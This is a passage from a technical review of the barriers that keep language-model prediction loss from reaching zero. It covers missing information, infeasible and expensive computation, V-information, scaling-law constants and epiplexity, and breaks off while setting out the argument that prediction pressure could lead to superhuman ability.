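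Luo and colleagues found that transformers trained in either direction pay particular attention to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the context. They suspect that such biases contribute to the difference in loss. The clearest evidence comes from their third set of models, which processed every text in the same shuffled order. The chain rule gives these models the same ideal total loss as the forward and backward models, but their actual losses were far higher.

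Shuffling scatters neighbouring words, so a preference for nearby tokens becomes much less useful. It also makes the ideal computation harder, because predicting the 500th word from the 3rd, the 78th and the 912th would require averaging over everything that might fill the gaps. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Attention can't fully explain the difference between forward and backward models, because most of the GRUs and LSTMs showed it too, and they have no attention layers.

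### Whether the training objective favours a direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that next-token training is unaffected by whether text runs forward or backward. In his central theorem, he describes how to adjust a network so that its loss on a reversed corpus exactly equals its loss on the original. The adjustment only relabels the vocabulary and, if necessary, renumbers the positions. He concludes that training on a corpus and on its reversal should produce indistinguishable learning curves.

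Much of his argument is compatible with the experiments. The lowest possible loss is the same in both directions, and nothing in the formula for log loss favors either one. A one-way pattern in the text doesn't necessarily make one direction harder to predict either. In English, "u" is almost certain after "q", but "q" is rare before "u". Predicting "qu" forwards therefore incurs nearly all the loss on the "q", while predicting it backwards splits the same total loss between the two letters.

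The conflict is over the learning curves, and the proof doesn't support the conclusion about them. A language model's causal mask prevents it from using tokens that it has yet to predict. The proof reverses this mask together with the text, so the network still predicts each token from the tokens that came before it in the original. A real backward model has to predict each token from those that came after it. Relabelling the digits of a network that multiplies primes won't turn it into one that factors their product. If it did, any network that computes a one-way permutation could be converted into one of the same size that inverts the permutation, which then wouldn't be one-way.

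Sahasrabudhe presents his paper as a theoretical position and reports no experiments. He expects any departures from equality to come from details such as tokenizers and finite samples, and to be small for large corpora. The measured differences in ordinary text are small, but they mostly have the same sign and tend to grow with model size and context length, which would be surprising if they came only from such details.

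## Telling the three barriers apart

A loss of 2 bits on a token looks the same whichever barrier caused it, but two experiments help to find the cause. The context test gives the predictor more text and keeps its computation fixed. The computation test uses the same context but adds layers or parameters, or lets the predictor reason more before it answers.

### The context test and the computation test

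| Barrier | More context, same computation | More computation, same context |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Loss falls if the new text supplies the information | Average loss never falls below the conditional entropy |
| Infeasible computation | Loss falls if the new text gives away the answer or a secret, such as a key | Loss stays the same at every budget that anyone could afford |
| Expensive computation | Loss falls if the new text contains intermediate results | Loss falls once the budget is large enough |

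A falling loss in the computation test is the easiest result to interpret. If the context and the training text haven't changed, at least the part of the loss that disappeared was due to too little computation.

A falling loss in the context test is more ambiguous. Suppose a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes, and an added sentence gives the smaller one. The loss on the larger prime drops from nearly 1,000 bits to almost nothing, because finding it now takes only a division. But the product already determined both primes, so the sentence added no information in Shannon's sense. The experimenter has to work out whether the original text already implied the added sentence, which is often as hard as the original question.

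Longer contexts also let a language model perform more operations. Lufkin and colleagues partly controlled for this when they shuffled the distant text. The shuffled context was just as long but less informative, so the extra operations can't explain the whole benefit of a long context.

Majumdar divides the entropy into a "resolvable floor", which auxiliary context lowers, and a "subjective floor", which it doesn't. More parameters and training data change neither. Both floors are entropies, so in theory neither includes the effect of infeasible computation, but in a measurement that effect would look like part of one or the other.

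If the loss doesn't fall in the computation test, the test may have used too little computation. Suppose a text prints the hash of a random twelve-character password and then the password. The first character has 62 possible values, so guessing it without using the hash gives a loss of 5.95 bits. In an hour, a machine that computes a trillion hashes per second can check about a millionth of the passwords, which reduces the loss on that character by about 6 millionths of a bit. In fifty years it can check half of them and reduce the loss by 3 bits. An experimenter who stopped after an hour would see no change and might conclude that the character was a matter of chance. Similarly, every public attempt to factor RSA-260 failed until September 2026.

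The predictor must also know how to use the extra computation. Dong and colleagues' model, for example, needed training before reasoning improved its predictions.

### What no feasible test can settle

Suppose one file contains a million bits recorded from electronic noise, and another contains a million bits from a pseudorandom generator with a secret 128-bit seed. A predictor's loss on the noise is all due to missing information, while nearly all its loss on the generator's output is due to infeasible computation.

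Without the seed, no feasible procedure can examine the generator's files and the noise files and reliably name the barrier for each. For example, a procedure that answered "infeasible" for 60% of the generator's files and 10% of the noise files would distinguish them with an advantage of 0.5. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out any such efficient test. This applies to the context test, the computation test and any feasible combination of them.

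Someone who has the seed can prove that the loss was computational by regenerating the file. A noise file would almost never match the output of any seed, because 128-bit seeds can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible files.

There is no corresponding proof that a file is random. Finzi and colleagues cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a limit L and cannot prove that a particular string needs a program longer than L bits. They note that L is often no more than a few thousand. So nobody can prove that a particular million-bit file has no short program behind it, even though almost all such files have none. People who need to classify a file usually rely on evidence of where it came from, such as the source code of the program that wrote it.

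### Information that a class of predictors can use

A narrower question has a measurable answer: how much does a context help a stated class of predictors? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this quantity V-information. V is a set of predictors, for example all networks of a certain size. Each predictor f in V takes a context x, or no context at all (written ∅), and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss in the class:

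H_V(Y | X) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of E[−log f[x](y)]

The V-information from X to Y is the amount by which the context lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can return some distribution after reading a context, V must also contain a predictor that returns that distribution for every context. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. The context test changes only X, and the computation test changes only V, by enlarging it.

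For example, suppose a text records two fair coin tosses and then says whether they matched. Let V contain every predictor that looks at only one item of the context. Either toss alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so the V-entropy is 1 bit with or without the context, and the V-information is 0. A program then replaces the two tosses with the number of heads and the result of the first toss. The number of heads is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 or 2 if they match. A predictor in V can look at that number and be certain, so the V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the replacement.

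Mutual information can't grow in this way, because no function of X has more mutual information with Y than X has (the data processing inequality). Xu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for machine learning, and give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but makes it far more useful to any real reader. Written reasoning can help a language model in the same way, by converting information already in the context into a form that the final pass can use.

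Researchers can estimate V-information from samples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, with one part that grows with the flexibility of V and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. But the estimate applies only to V. If the estimate is close to zero for networks of one size, a larger network might still be able to use the context, or the context might contain nothing relevant.

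### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model's predictions instead. They looked for tokens on which a small model was uncertain. If the large model was confident, they called the small model's uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it came from a lack of knowledge. If the large model was also uncertain, they called the small model's uncertainty "aleatoric-like", after the usual word for uncertainty due to chance.

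They then tested whether the difference can be detected from the small model's internal state. Their main test text was Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model couldn't have memorized them. They selected tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits and the large model's was either close to zero or in the same range. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from the small model's activations which group each token belonged to. To prevent easy shortcuts, they made the groups the same size and gave them the same mix of preceding tokens.

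The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen epistemic token above a randomly chosen aleatoric-like one. Random guessing gives 0.5. All the probes were trained only on Wikipedia text.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, judged by 30B | LLaMA 7B, judged by 65B | Pythia 1.4B, judged by 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
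| European Parliament | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A threshold on the small model's entropy scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia, so the probes were using information beyond the degree of uncertainty. But the task was artificially easy because it left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens, the accuracy of a 7B probe evaluated against the 65B model fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

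The labels come from a computation test with two budgets, so they share its weaknesses. The epistemic tokens tended to be dates, people and technical vocabulary, which suggests that the larger model's advantage was often in memory rather than reasoning. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the aleatoric-like group includes tokens about which the large model lacks knowledge. Dice rolls would fall into this group, but so would a random key printed after its hash and any calculation too long for the 65-billion-parameter model.

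Their other method needs no larger model to make its predictions. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate answers, then a marker for a new document, then the same prompt again. They expected the model to copy the candidate if it was missing a fact, but not if several answers were reasonable. The AUC was 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, but 0.53 to 0.54 with Pythia models, which is hardly better than guessing. In one comparison, the AUC fell to 0.56 without the document marker.

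This method ought to distinguish a dice roll from a hashed key, at least for an ideal model. Another document with the same hash will contain the same key, while another roll of the die is independent of the first. But the method can't distinguish the key from an unknown person's birthday, which is also the same in every accurate document, even though the barrier to predicting the birthday is missing information rather than computation.

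### Disagreement between models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, look for reducible loss in the disagreements between models. They combine the predictions of several similar models, such as models that differ only in their random starting point, and measure how much lower the combined loss is than the members' average. If E is the conditional entropy, then

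average loss − E = (average loss − combined loss) + (combined loss − E)

They call the first bracket the visible part because anyone can measure it without knowing E. The second bracket is the invisible part, which includes every error the models share.

Suppose two models predict a fair coin, and one gives heads a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. Their average loss is 1.32 bits. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling gives 0.5 for each side and a loss of 1 bit, so the visible part is 0.32 bits and the invisible part is zero. Now suppose they predict the first bit of a key from its hash. Both give 0.5, so they agree and the visible part is zero. Since E is also close to zero, the whole 1 bit is invisible. Disagreement between models can therefore show that some loss is reducible, but the loss that remains when they agree isn't necessarily due to missing information.

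Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 such comparisons between public models on web text from August 2026. Larger models disagreed less, but the disagreement shrank more slowly than the estimated invisible part of the reducible loss, so the visible share grew. At the larger model sizes, disagreement also predicted where a much bigger reference model would do better, more accurately than a probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues used.

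They name uncertainty about E as their main limitation. They use 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334), or about 0.46 bits per byte. This is far below the 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character that De Giuli extrapolated for older web text. An English character is usually one byte, so the difference in units hardly affects the comparison. The texts differ, but the gap also shows how uncertain estimates of E are.

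### The constant in scaling laws

Scaling laws include a constant that researchers often interpret as the entropy of text. Different researchers have fitted different values for this constant, even for the models behind the Chinchilla law.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the position and colour of each point in one of the original graphs. Their fit raised the constant from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced the discrepancy to the original team averaging the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. Rounding in the published exponents made the printed formula fit even worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports further fits to 217 of the runs.

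| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | Constant, nats per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 240 reconstructed runs | 1.82 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 217 runs, errors measured on the log of the loss | 1.89 | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* |
| 217 runs, errors measured on the loss itself | 1.91 | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* |

These corrections are large compared with the loss that scaling can remove. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a loss 0.25 nats above its constant term, while the formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss only 0.16 nats above its own.

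Better optimisation solves only part of the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for formulas that fitted each set at least as well as the formula from the standard procedure. Within a set, these formulas gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The forecasts went up to 300 times the largest training run. The constant is a forecast for unlimited scale, so there is little reason to expect it to be more certain than these estimates.

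The choice of formula can matter even more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code. A Chinchilla-type formula gave a constant of 0.219 nats per token. Farseer, a more flexible formula, fitted the same runs slightly better, predicted three larger runs more accurately, and gave a constant of less than a millionth of a nat. The best of the larger runs had a loss of 0.254, so the estimated entropy of code is about 86% of that loss with the first formula and almost none of it with Farseer.

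The argument for the near-zero value is that almost every long passage in a finite corpus occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it. But almost every long sequence in a file of dice rolls also occurs only once, and nobody could predict the next roll. The argument shows that a model could memorize its corpus, not that new code has no entropy.

Even a perfectly fitted scaling law would not separate entropy from infeasible computation. Two corpora could each contain many random 128-bit keys, each printed after a hash. In one corpus, each hash is computed from the key that follows it, and in the other, from a different random key. The true entropy of the first corpus is lower by about 128 bits per key, but every feasible model would have almost the same loss on both, except on the last few bytes of each key. A scaling law fitted to feasible models would therefore give almost the same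 constant for both.

Agreement between different models doesn't remove this problem. Cagnetta and colleagues found that several kinds of network approached the same loss at each context length, and took this as confirmation that they were measuring a property of the text. The agreement is evidence against the result coming from a quirk of one design, but all of the networks were feasible and would have failed on the same keys.

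### Eight kinds of text

The table applies the two tests to some common cases. In several of them, different tokens of the same text face different barriers.

| What the predictor must produce | Main barrier | What context would help | What computation would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a dice roll | Missing information | An earlier report of the roll | None |
| A paper's abstract, before the paper | Missing information | The paper itself, though the author still chooses the wording | Better inference from the title and field |
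| A six-digit PIN, after its unsalted hash | Expensive computation | A note of the PIN | Up to a million trials |
| A random 128-bit key, after its hash | Infeasible computation | A copy of the key | None that anyone could afford, except for the last few bytes |
| The next line of a proof | Expensive computation, plus the author's choice of route | An outline of the proof | A search for valid steps |
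| A results section | Missing information, plus some arithmetic | The raw measurements | Working out percentages and totals from numbers already given |
| A news story | Missing information | Other reports of the same event | Better odds from earlier events |
| A program's output, after its source code | Any of the three | The program's inputs, or a record of its intermediate steps | Running the program |

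The barrier to predicting a program's output depends on what the program prints. If a short program prints the thousandth prime, the code determines the answer (7,919), and the only barrier is the amount of computation needed to find it. If it prints the time of day, the predictor lacks the necessary information. If it prints a hash of a secret key and then the key, predicting the key from the hash is computationally infeasible.

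When a text contains a program's real output, somebody has run the program, so the calculation was feasible. It may still have taken a supercomputer a month, which is far more computation than any model uses on a token. Similarly, someone found each published proof, perhaps after years of work. But how long the author worked doesn't determine which barrier the reader faces, because the owner of a key can print its hash in a fraction of a second.

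All eight entries assume that training finds a suitable method whenever one fits within the budget, but training can fail to find it. Suppose each line of a corpus contains 1,000 random bits followed by the parity of a fixed, secret subset of them. A network with the subset built in could compute the parity with little computation. Training by small adjustments would have difficulty finding the subset, as it did with the parity of 50 bits, although ordinary algebra recovers it from a little more than 1,000 lines. If a random tenth of the printed parities are wrong, the algebra fails too, and nobody knows an efficient replacement. In both cases, more computation per token would leave the loss unchanged, just as it would if the information were missing. Finzi and colleagues suggest handling this by restricting the class of predictors to those that a given training procedure can reach.

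## Which barriers reward a more capable predictor

Next-token training favours a more capable model only to the extent that the loss falls as the model improves. The pressure on a predictor is the fall in its average log loss from a small increase in ability:

pressure(a) = −Σ f_k × dL_k/da

Here a is the predictor's ability, k indexes the kinds of token in the text, f_k is the fraction of tokens of kind k, and L_k is the average loss on those tokens at ability a. The minus sign makes the pressure positive when the loss is falling. Operations, serial steps, parameters and length of training all contribute to ability, so a has to stand for one way of increasing them, such as repeatedly doubling the computation. The choice matters because widening a network doesn't improve prediction of a token that needs more serial steps.

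The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the total gain from a more capable predictor on ordinary text. Starting from 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, doubling both lowers the predicted loss by about 0.046 nats, or 0.067 bits, per token. This takes four times the computation, so the gain is about 0.03 bits per token for each doubling of computation. Some of it comes from new facts in the additional training text rather than from greater ability. The formula also can't show which tokens the gain comes from.

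If the context and training text stay the same, improving a particular model changes neither the conditional entropy nor the lowest loss that any feasible predictor could reach. It can reduce only the loss due to computation that is feasible but demanding, so all the pressure to improve comes from that loss.

### Pressure when information is missing

A token that the preceding text doesn't fully determine still produces pressure until the predictor makes full use of the evidence in that text. Suppose that 30% of a forum's users write "colour" and the rest write "color". A predictor that uses only these percentages has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the word. A better one uses words such as "lorry" or "apartment" earlier in the post to assign 98% probability to one spelling, which lowers the average loss to 0.14 bits. If the text contains no further evidence about the spelling, 0.14 bits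 is the conditional entropy, and the word no longer produces pressure.

The pressure to improve weakens well before inference is perfect, because small errors in a probability add very little to the loss. A predictor that gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads loses an average of 0.029 bits per flip more than it has to. At 51%, the excess is 0.0003 bits, since excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

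Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, in which tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. The model was given a starting state rounded to 10 bits and had to predict the state after a time in which small errors grow by a factor of about 10 trillion. The rounding had removed the information needed for the prediction, and the loss was almost the same as without the starting state. The model did lower its loss by learning roughly how often the system visits each region of its butterfly-shaped path, but it had nothing more to gain from the starting state.

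### Pressure when the computation is infeasible

If a text prints the hash of a random 128-bit key and then the key itself, the loss on the key could in theory fall by almost 128 bits. But no attainable ability would noticeably lower the loss on the key's early bytes, so they put practically no pressure on a predictor to improve. That pressure depends on how much a small gain in the predictor's present ability would lower the loss, not on how far the loss could fall in theory.

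Predicting the last few bytes of the key takes a lot of computation, and each doubling of the number of trials saves an average of 1 bit. Suppose a corpus contains one such key in every hundred million tokens. Each doubling then saves a hundred-millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than the total for ordinary text. A model with limited parameters would improve its predictions more by using them for almost anything else.

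Learning can be infeasible in the same way. *The program is still there* (2026) considers N-bit strings that a fast program of only about √N bits can generate. If one-way functions exist, then for some of these strings no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program of even N/2 bits. As an illustration (the theorem is asymptotic), a million-bit string could have a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but a polynomial-time search would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits. If P = NP, however, a polynomial-time algorithm could build a string's shortest fast program one bit at a time.

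### Gradual and sudden gains

Expensive computation produces pressure wherever a reachable gain in ability lowers the loss. The loss can fall gradually or all at once.

In a detective story with six equally likely suspects, ruling out three of them reduces uncertainty about the culprit by 1 bit. A predictor that understands some of the clues does better than one that understands none, so each small gain in understanding improves prediction.

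When a predictor must compute the parity of 50 bits, its loss stays at 1 bit until it includes all 50, and then drops to zero. A predictor that includes 49 of them gets no more reward than one that includes none. Training by small adjustments follows the slope of the loss, which is zero on both sides of the drop, so it has trouble finding a method that computes the parity.

Sudden gains on individual tokens can still add up to a smooth average. If a corpus contains many multiplications, of one-digit to twenty-digit numbers, and a model masters one more digit with each increase in ability, the loss on each length drops suddenly but the average over all lengths declines in small steps. At any given ability, the pressure to improve comes from tokens just beyond what the model can predict. If the corpus contained only the twenty-digit multiplications, a weak model would have much less to guide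 it towards a general method.

Training a model to predict can also teach it something that the loss never scores directly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses cellular automata, rows of on–off cells like those of rule 30, and hides the results of some input patterns throughout training. A wrong guess about a hidden result causes errors in visible cells two or more steps later, so the loss on the visible cells rewards a model for inferring the hidden part of the rule.

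### Epiplexity

Pressure concerns the next improvement, while epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn altogether. Time-bounded entropy is the average loss of P*, the program with the smallest total of length and loss within T steps, and epiplexity is that program's length in bits:

S_T(X) = |P*|

A million fair coin tosses have very low epiplexity, because a tiny program that gives every sequence the same probability is as good as any. The endlessly repeated string 0101 also has very low epiplexity, since a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains regularities that take a long program to describe but save more bits than the description uses.

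Pseudorandom data are like the coin tosses. Theorem 9 of *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which shows that their time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal, has a second half about their structure. For a generator G with n bits of output,

S_poly(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

Here c is a fixed constant and ε is again the largest advantage of any polynomial-time test. For the program that gives every string equal probability, program length plus loss is at most n plus a constant, so the total for P* can't be higher. The loss makes up more than n − 2 − nε bits of that total, which leaves at most a constant plus nε for the program. With a million bits of output and an ε below one in a million, nε is less than 1 bit. A feasible predictor therefore has almost nothing to learn from such data, even though the generator is a short program that runs quickly.

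Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If ℓ(u) is the loss per token after u training tokens and D is the total number of training tokens, integration by parts gives

area = ∫ (ℓ(u) − ℓ(D)) du = ∫ u × (−ℓ′(u)) du

The last factor, −ℓ′(u), is the pressure when ability means the amount of training. The estimate weights each fall in the loss by the number of tokens seen before it, so a fall of 1 bit after a million tokens adds a million bits. The estimate is therefore small when the loss drops at once or never drops. However, it would greatly overstate the structure in a short method that takes a long time to find, such as parity.

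Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. Their more careful method, requential coding, trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network, and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student. The number of bits added at each step is roughly the divergence between the two networks' predictions, so a long stretch of training in which neither network learns anything adds very few. The area estimate is usually several times higher, but the two methods rank similar data sets in much the same order. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that a typical measurement takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

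Finzi and colleagues use the Chinchilla law to derive a formula for the area estimate when computation is unlimited but the amount of text is fixed. With their values for language, a trillion tokens contain roughly 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. This is about 3% of the total information, and the rest is counted as random. Finzi and colleagues estimate that language contains more structure than the same number of tokens of images or video.

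### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three cellular automata to compare kinds of data directly. In each example, the transformer received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the final row, 48 steps later. The team first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row, so that the examples showed its settled behaviour. The transformers had one to nine layers and many widths, and the team used requential coding to measure the information in 100 million tokens of final rows.

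| Rule | New value of each cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is on | No progress | Maximal | Practically none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is on | Keeps falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

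Rule 15 is easy to predict because 48 flips cancel out, so the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 places. With rule 54, the cells form moving patterns that collide in regular ways. A network can keep learning more of these regularities, and each one improves its predictions.

The three rules do not match the three barriers one to one, because none of the rules involves missing information or infeasible computation. The starting row always determines the final row. Computing the final row takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Rule 15 takes little computation even for a small network, while rule 54 takes a lot and the gains are gradual.

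Rule 30 gives the same flat loss curve as coin tosses or a secure pseudorandom generator. Finzi and colleagues call its output "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation", but this is true only if the limit is very tight. When they used eight steps instead of 48, a transformer learned to predict the final row from the starting row. The barrier at 48 steps is therefore best described as a need for a lot of computation, where prediction improves suddenly at a point that none of the networks reached.

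The network probably has too few serial steps. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers predicted the next row well but struggled to predict several rows ahead without the rows in between. Even when given the rule, they had trouble predicting more than two steps ahead. A network that wrote out all 48 rows would have to apply rule 30 only once per row, and would have a much better chance of learning it.

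The results for rule 30 also show that measured values can be far from those the definition gives. A short program can apply the rule 48 times to every starting row in the data set. If each cell is one token, this takes about 5 billion cell updates, far less computation than the networks used. So by the definition, rule 30 should have low entropy and low epiplexity at these time limits, like rule 15. Finzi and colleagues list the use of a single network design as one source of error and expect its effect to be minor in most cases, but for rule 30 it determines the result.

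*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that doesn't depend on how a model learns. The pressure on a real model does depend on how it learns, so measured values of epiplexity may be a better guide to that pressure than exact values would be. The measured values apply only to networks trained in a similar way.

### Predictors that need more structure than the generator

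A predictor may have to learn methods that the process behind the data never uses. Finzi and colleagues argue this from the difference between producing a text and computing its probability. Let z stand for the hidden choices behind a text x, such as the identity of the murderer. Then

P(x) = Σ P(z) × P(x | z)

A writer needs only one value of z, but the probability of the text depends on every value that could have led to it. With unlimited time, a predictor could try them all, using a program hardly longer than the generator. With limited time, it needs a quicker way to infer z from x, which can make its program longer. The argument applies to any model that must assign high probability to its training data, including models that don't work from left to right.

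Their experiments with hidden information fit this argument. Measured epiplexity grew as the team removed more starting cells from the rule 30 examples. In the experiment with a table of symbol probabilities, it was highest when only some columns were missing, so that the model had to learn both to read the table and to count.

Limited computation can also force a predictor to learn large-scale patterns that aren't stated in the generator's rules. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a few lines of code produce "gliders" and other shapes that move and collide. A predictor without time to simulate every step can still do fairly well if it has learned many of these shapes and what happens when they collide, but describing them takes a longer program than the game itself.

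Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first predicted intermediate rows four steps apart. At low budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with computation. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. A more capable predictor can therefore contain less structure than a weaker one. The team considers this unusual and expects more computation to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

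These measurements come from small artificial problems. Finzi and colleagues conjecture more generally that no fixed constant limits how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, even when the predictor has more time than the generator, but they don't prove it. They also haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

They do prove, assuming that one-way functions exist, that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the data's length in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. The theorem also doesn't compare the predictor with the generator. In the proof, the generator contains a secret key about a fifth as long as its output, so the generator is far longer than the minimum program length that the theorem guarantees for the predictor.

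A more capable predictor can also have a longer program than a feasible one, because a feasible predictor of pseudorandom output learns nothing about how the generator works. Context matters too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply if the learner is given the simulator's code. The code helps only a learner with enough computation to run it.

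### Whether more structure is more useful

High epiplexity means that a model can learn a lot from the data, but what it learns may be useless for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer epiplexity as an indicator of how well learning might transfer.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested the indicator on programs that generate artificial training data, by training networks first on this data and then on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to give a lower final loss on the articles (rank correlation −0.64). The loss on the artificial data was almost uncorrelated with that final loss (−0.08). This would be expected if the amount learned matters more than how predictable the data are.

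The measure was less good at choosing between similar programs. *PRECOCIAL* improved its programs by repeated search. In two of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, but the final one gave better results on the articles. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses predicted gains in epiplexity to choose or create training data, and reports better results than earlier methods for both. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects on practical grounds to training on the measure directly, because neither way of estimating it naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data. It proposes a simpler substitute that a model can optimise as it trains.

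## The argument from prediction pressure to superhuman cognition

When text takes a lot of computation to predict, training keeps rewarding a predictor for improving, even beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text. Some people conclude that training on human text could produce superhuman intelligence. The strength of their argument depends partly on what "superhuman" means.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

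A model is superhuman at prediction if its log loss is lower than people's on the same text. It outdoes the author if it does work the author never had to do, such as factoring a product that the author made by multiplying two primes. It is superhuman in general if it is better than any person at tasks other than prediction, such as designing drugs or running a company. Warnings about advanced AI are mostly about this general ability.

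A system can be superhuman in one way without being superhuman in others. A ten-line program that factors 8,633 into 89 and 97 solves a harder problem than an author who multiplied the two numbers, but it can't do anything else.

A model that predicts people superhumanly well may still perform no better than they do. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter imagines a future GPT that has learned from every human chess game and no computer games. Predicting the moves of a top player like Magnus Carlsen would take a brilliant understanding of chess. But a model that plays as Carlsen would still lose to Stockfish, a program that looks for the best move.

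Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the order of a text can bring out more of a model's ability. If the game records name the winner before the moves, a user can start with "white wins" and have a good enough predictor supply the moves. This might raise the standard of play, but white also wins when black blunders, so the model could predict weak play by black instead.

### People against models at predicting tokens

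Even small language models seem to predict text better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people repeatedly guess the next token of a web page and showed them the right answer after each guess. The participants got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

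People aren't used to thinking in tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because whole words are more familiar to people, since the restriction also removed many of the rare names that models predict well.

The percentage of correct guesses ignores the probabilities, which are what log loss measures. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so a second game asked for comparisons. Each player saw a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one from a small language model, and said how likely each was to be real. If a person thinks that another token x is r(x) times as likely as the real one, the probability that this person gives to the real token is

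1 / (1 + Σ r(x))

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose the real token is "tea", and a player considers "coffee" half as likely and everything else together a quarter as likely. The player's probability for "tea" is then 1/1.75, or 57%. Because the small model proposed mostly plausible tokens, about ten comparisons per passage were enough for a rough estimate of the sum.

On this measure, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. However, the players could choose only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues think part of the high loss comes from people's difficulty stating calibrated probabilities.

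Much of the models' advantage may come from knowledge rather than computation. A model has read far more than any person, so its training text can include a name or stock phrase that the player doesn't know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same problem and adds that a model could beat people at this game and still be bad at planning. People also write more coherently than GPT-2 even though they predict text less well, since a writer needs only one reasonable continuation.

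Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay presents an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that skill at predicting single tokens doesn't carry over to long texts. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, that is about 37% for a text of 1,000 tokens, and halving e only doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of making no errors. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the text. Several people in the same discussion objected that models can notice and correct their mistakes.

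### Four premises

To get from next-token prediction to general superhuman ability, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. Some tokens reward computation beyond what people do.
2. These tokens carry enough weight in the average loss to affect training.
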